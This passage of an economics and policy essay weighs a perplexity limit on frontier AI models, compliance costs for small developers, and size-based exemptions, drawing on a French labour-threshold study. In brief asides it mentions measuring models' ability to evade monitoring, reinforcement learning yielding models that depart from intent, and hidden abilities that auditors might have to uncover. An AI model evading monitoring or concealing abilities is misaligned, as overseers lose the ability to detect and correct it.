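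Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would shift effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. Of these measures, tracking a model's ability after all its training is the most likely to reach a small follower.

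#### What a perplexity limit would do to entry

A limit at the frontier would not affect small firms at first, since their base models predict text less well than the leaders', and it might even help them. In Sutton's model, rising spending on quality keeps the number of firms small. If the leaders couldn't improve their base models, this escalation would stop for base models, and followers could catch up. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need about 27 months, so a pause of a few months would close only part of the gap. The leaders could also spend more on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, and keep their lead that way.

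Larsen and colleagues support a limit but worry that leading developers would keep discovering better methods without applying them to large models, and that others could steal those methods or learn of them through leaks. A small firm outside the agreement could then train a strong base model much sooner than its own research would allow.

The limit might also reach a capable follower too late, because a model that owes much of its ability to distillation or reinforcement learning can be more capable than its perplexity suggests. Calculating a perplexity score costs little, but auditing it could cost a small developer far more. Larsen and colleagues say that to trust the score, auditors would have to read the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

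### Compliance as a cost of entry

A small firm spreads the cost of writing a safety plan or running an audit over fewer sales. One of the best-known cost estimates for the AI Act covers a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The first year would cost very roughly $400,000.

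The duties for models with systemic risk include adversarial testing and protection against theft, so they probably cost more. Suppose a developer needs ten specialists at $300,000 each and spends $1 million on outside tests, or $4 million a year in all. The table compares both amounts with what developers have spent on models or research compute:

| Developer | Spending | $400,000 as a share | $4 million as a share |
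|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee, whole Trinity family | $20 million | 2% | 20% |
| MiniMax, research compute for a year | $141 million | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Z.ai, research compute for a year | $216 million | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI, research compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The $4 million is an illustration, not an estimate of what any law costs. If heavy duties cost that much, they would probably be a serious obstacle for a firm like Arcee and a minor one for MiniMax, which already spends 35 times as much on research compute. Arcee avoids most of this burden under existing laws because its largest model is well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

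Sutton's formula gives a similar result. The number of firms a market can hold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sunk cost, so raising that cost from $20 million to $24 million reduces the number by about 9%. Adding the same $4 million to a sunk cost of $1 billion reduces it by 0.2%. Compliance can therefore be a barrier in Bain's sense even though incumbents pay for it too.

Fines can also take a larger share of a small firm's turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

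The leading developers can absorb such costs and have more influence over the rules than newcomers do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for a federal law, according to ARI. They may want these laws for good reasons, but they already employ people to test models and write safety plans, whereas a newcomer would have to hire them.

### Why an exemption can keep firms small

Exempting firms below a certain size protects them but gives them a reason not to grow past it. Suppose crossing a revenue limit T adds a yearly cost K, and the firm keeps a share m of each extra dollar in profit. Growth past the limit pays only once revenue exceeds

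T + K/m

If the revenue limit is $500 million, compliance costs $4 million and the profit margin is 20%, a firm with revenue between $500 million and $520 million makes less profit than it would just below the limit. If compliance costs $40 million, the range extends to $700 million.

The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Such a firm must, for example, set up a works council and follow a more elaborate procedure for large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effects in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

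The economists began with a standard model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. In the data, more firms than expected are just below 50 employees and fewer are just above. The economists used the size of this distortion, together with the smaller number of large firms, to calculate how costly the rules must be to explain the pattern.

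The rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They cost the economy 3.4% of GDP with wages as inflexible as in France, and less if wages could fall freely. Some productive firms stayed too small, and less productive ones employed workers who could have produced more elsewhere. Workers lost most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained because they avoided the rules and paid lower wages.

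The French study is good evidence that firms respond to legal limits, but its estimates don't apply to AI. The labour rules made each additional worker more expensive, whereas much of the work of complying with an AI law is the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $10 billion. A French manufacturer can also stay at 49 employees for decades, while an AI developer that stops growing soon falls behind, so it will rarely turn down customers to avoid a few million dollars in compliance costs.

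Compute thresholds are easier to stay under than employee thresholds. A French firm that stops hiring produces less, but a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can still improve its model with better data and algorithms. Staying under a compute threshold therefore probably harms the economy less and weakens the law more. The compute estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro is 3% below the EU threshold, but it is far too uncertain to show that DeepSeek aimed to land just under it. Economists studying French firms could compare very large numbers of them, while only a few dozen models are anywhere near the EU threshold.

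A 2019 reform softened some of France's thresholds, so that some duties begin only after a firm has exceeded the limit for five years in a row. A delay that long would make little sense for AI, since GPT-4 was released less than five years ago.

### Should small developers be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption want new firms to challenge the leaders, and they want a regulator with limited staff to concentrate on the most important companies. Caputo (2025) writes that compute rules served both aims while capability depended on ever larger pre-training runs. Governments could see which companies were scaling up, predict roughly what their models would be able to do, and place the regulatory burden on the companies best able to bear it. Caputo argues that this is becoming less true as progress depends less on pre-training and more on other sources.

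The main objection to exempting low-revenue developers is that a model's capacity for harm does not depend on its developer's revenue. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, although its developer, Z.ai, had only about a fifth of the revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. If a leading developer refuses to help with an attack, the attacker may need to wait only a few months for a comparable model from an exempt company. An exemption would also reward small firms for spending less on safeguards than their competitors.

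One reply is that those months are useful because governments can learn from the leaders' tests what the next open-weight models will be able to do, and companies can fix some of their weaknesses in the meantime. This works for software flaws that people can fix quickly. It helps much less with biological weapons, where better defences may take years, and it fails if followers catch up faster than expected.

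The two sides are easier to reconcile if different duties have different triggers. Reporting serious incidents and giving the government early access to a model cost little, so a law could require them of any developer whose model exceeds a capability limit. It could require detailed safety plans and yearly audits only of large firms and the rare small firm designated because its model proves dangerous. The government would pay for the tests, and a firm like Arcee would face costs closer to $400,000 than to $4 million. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release, with a deadline short enough that a small firm could afford to wait.
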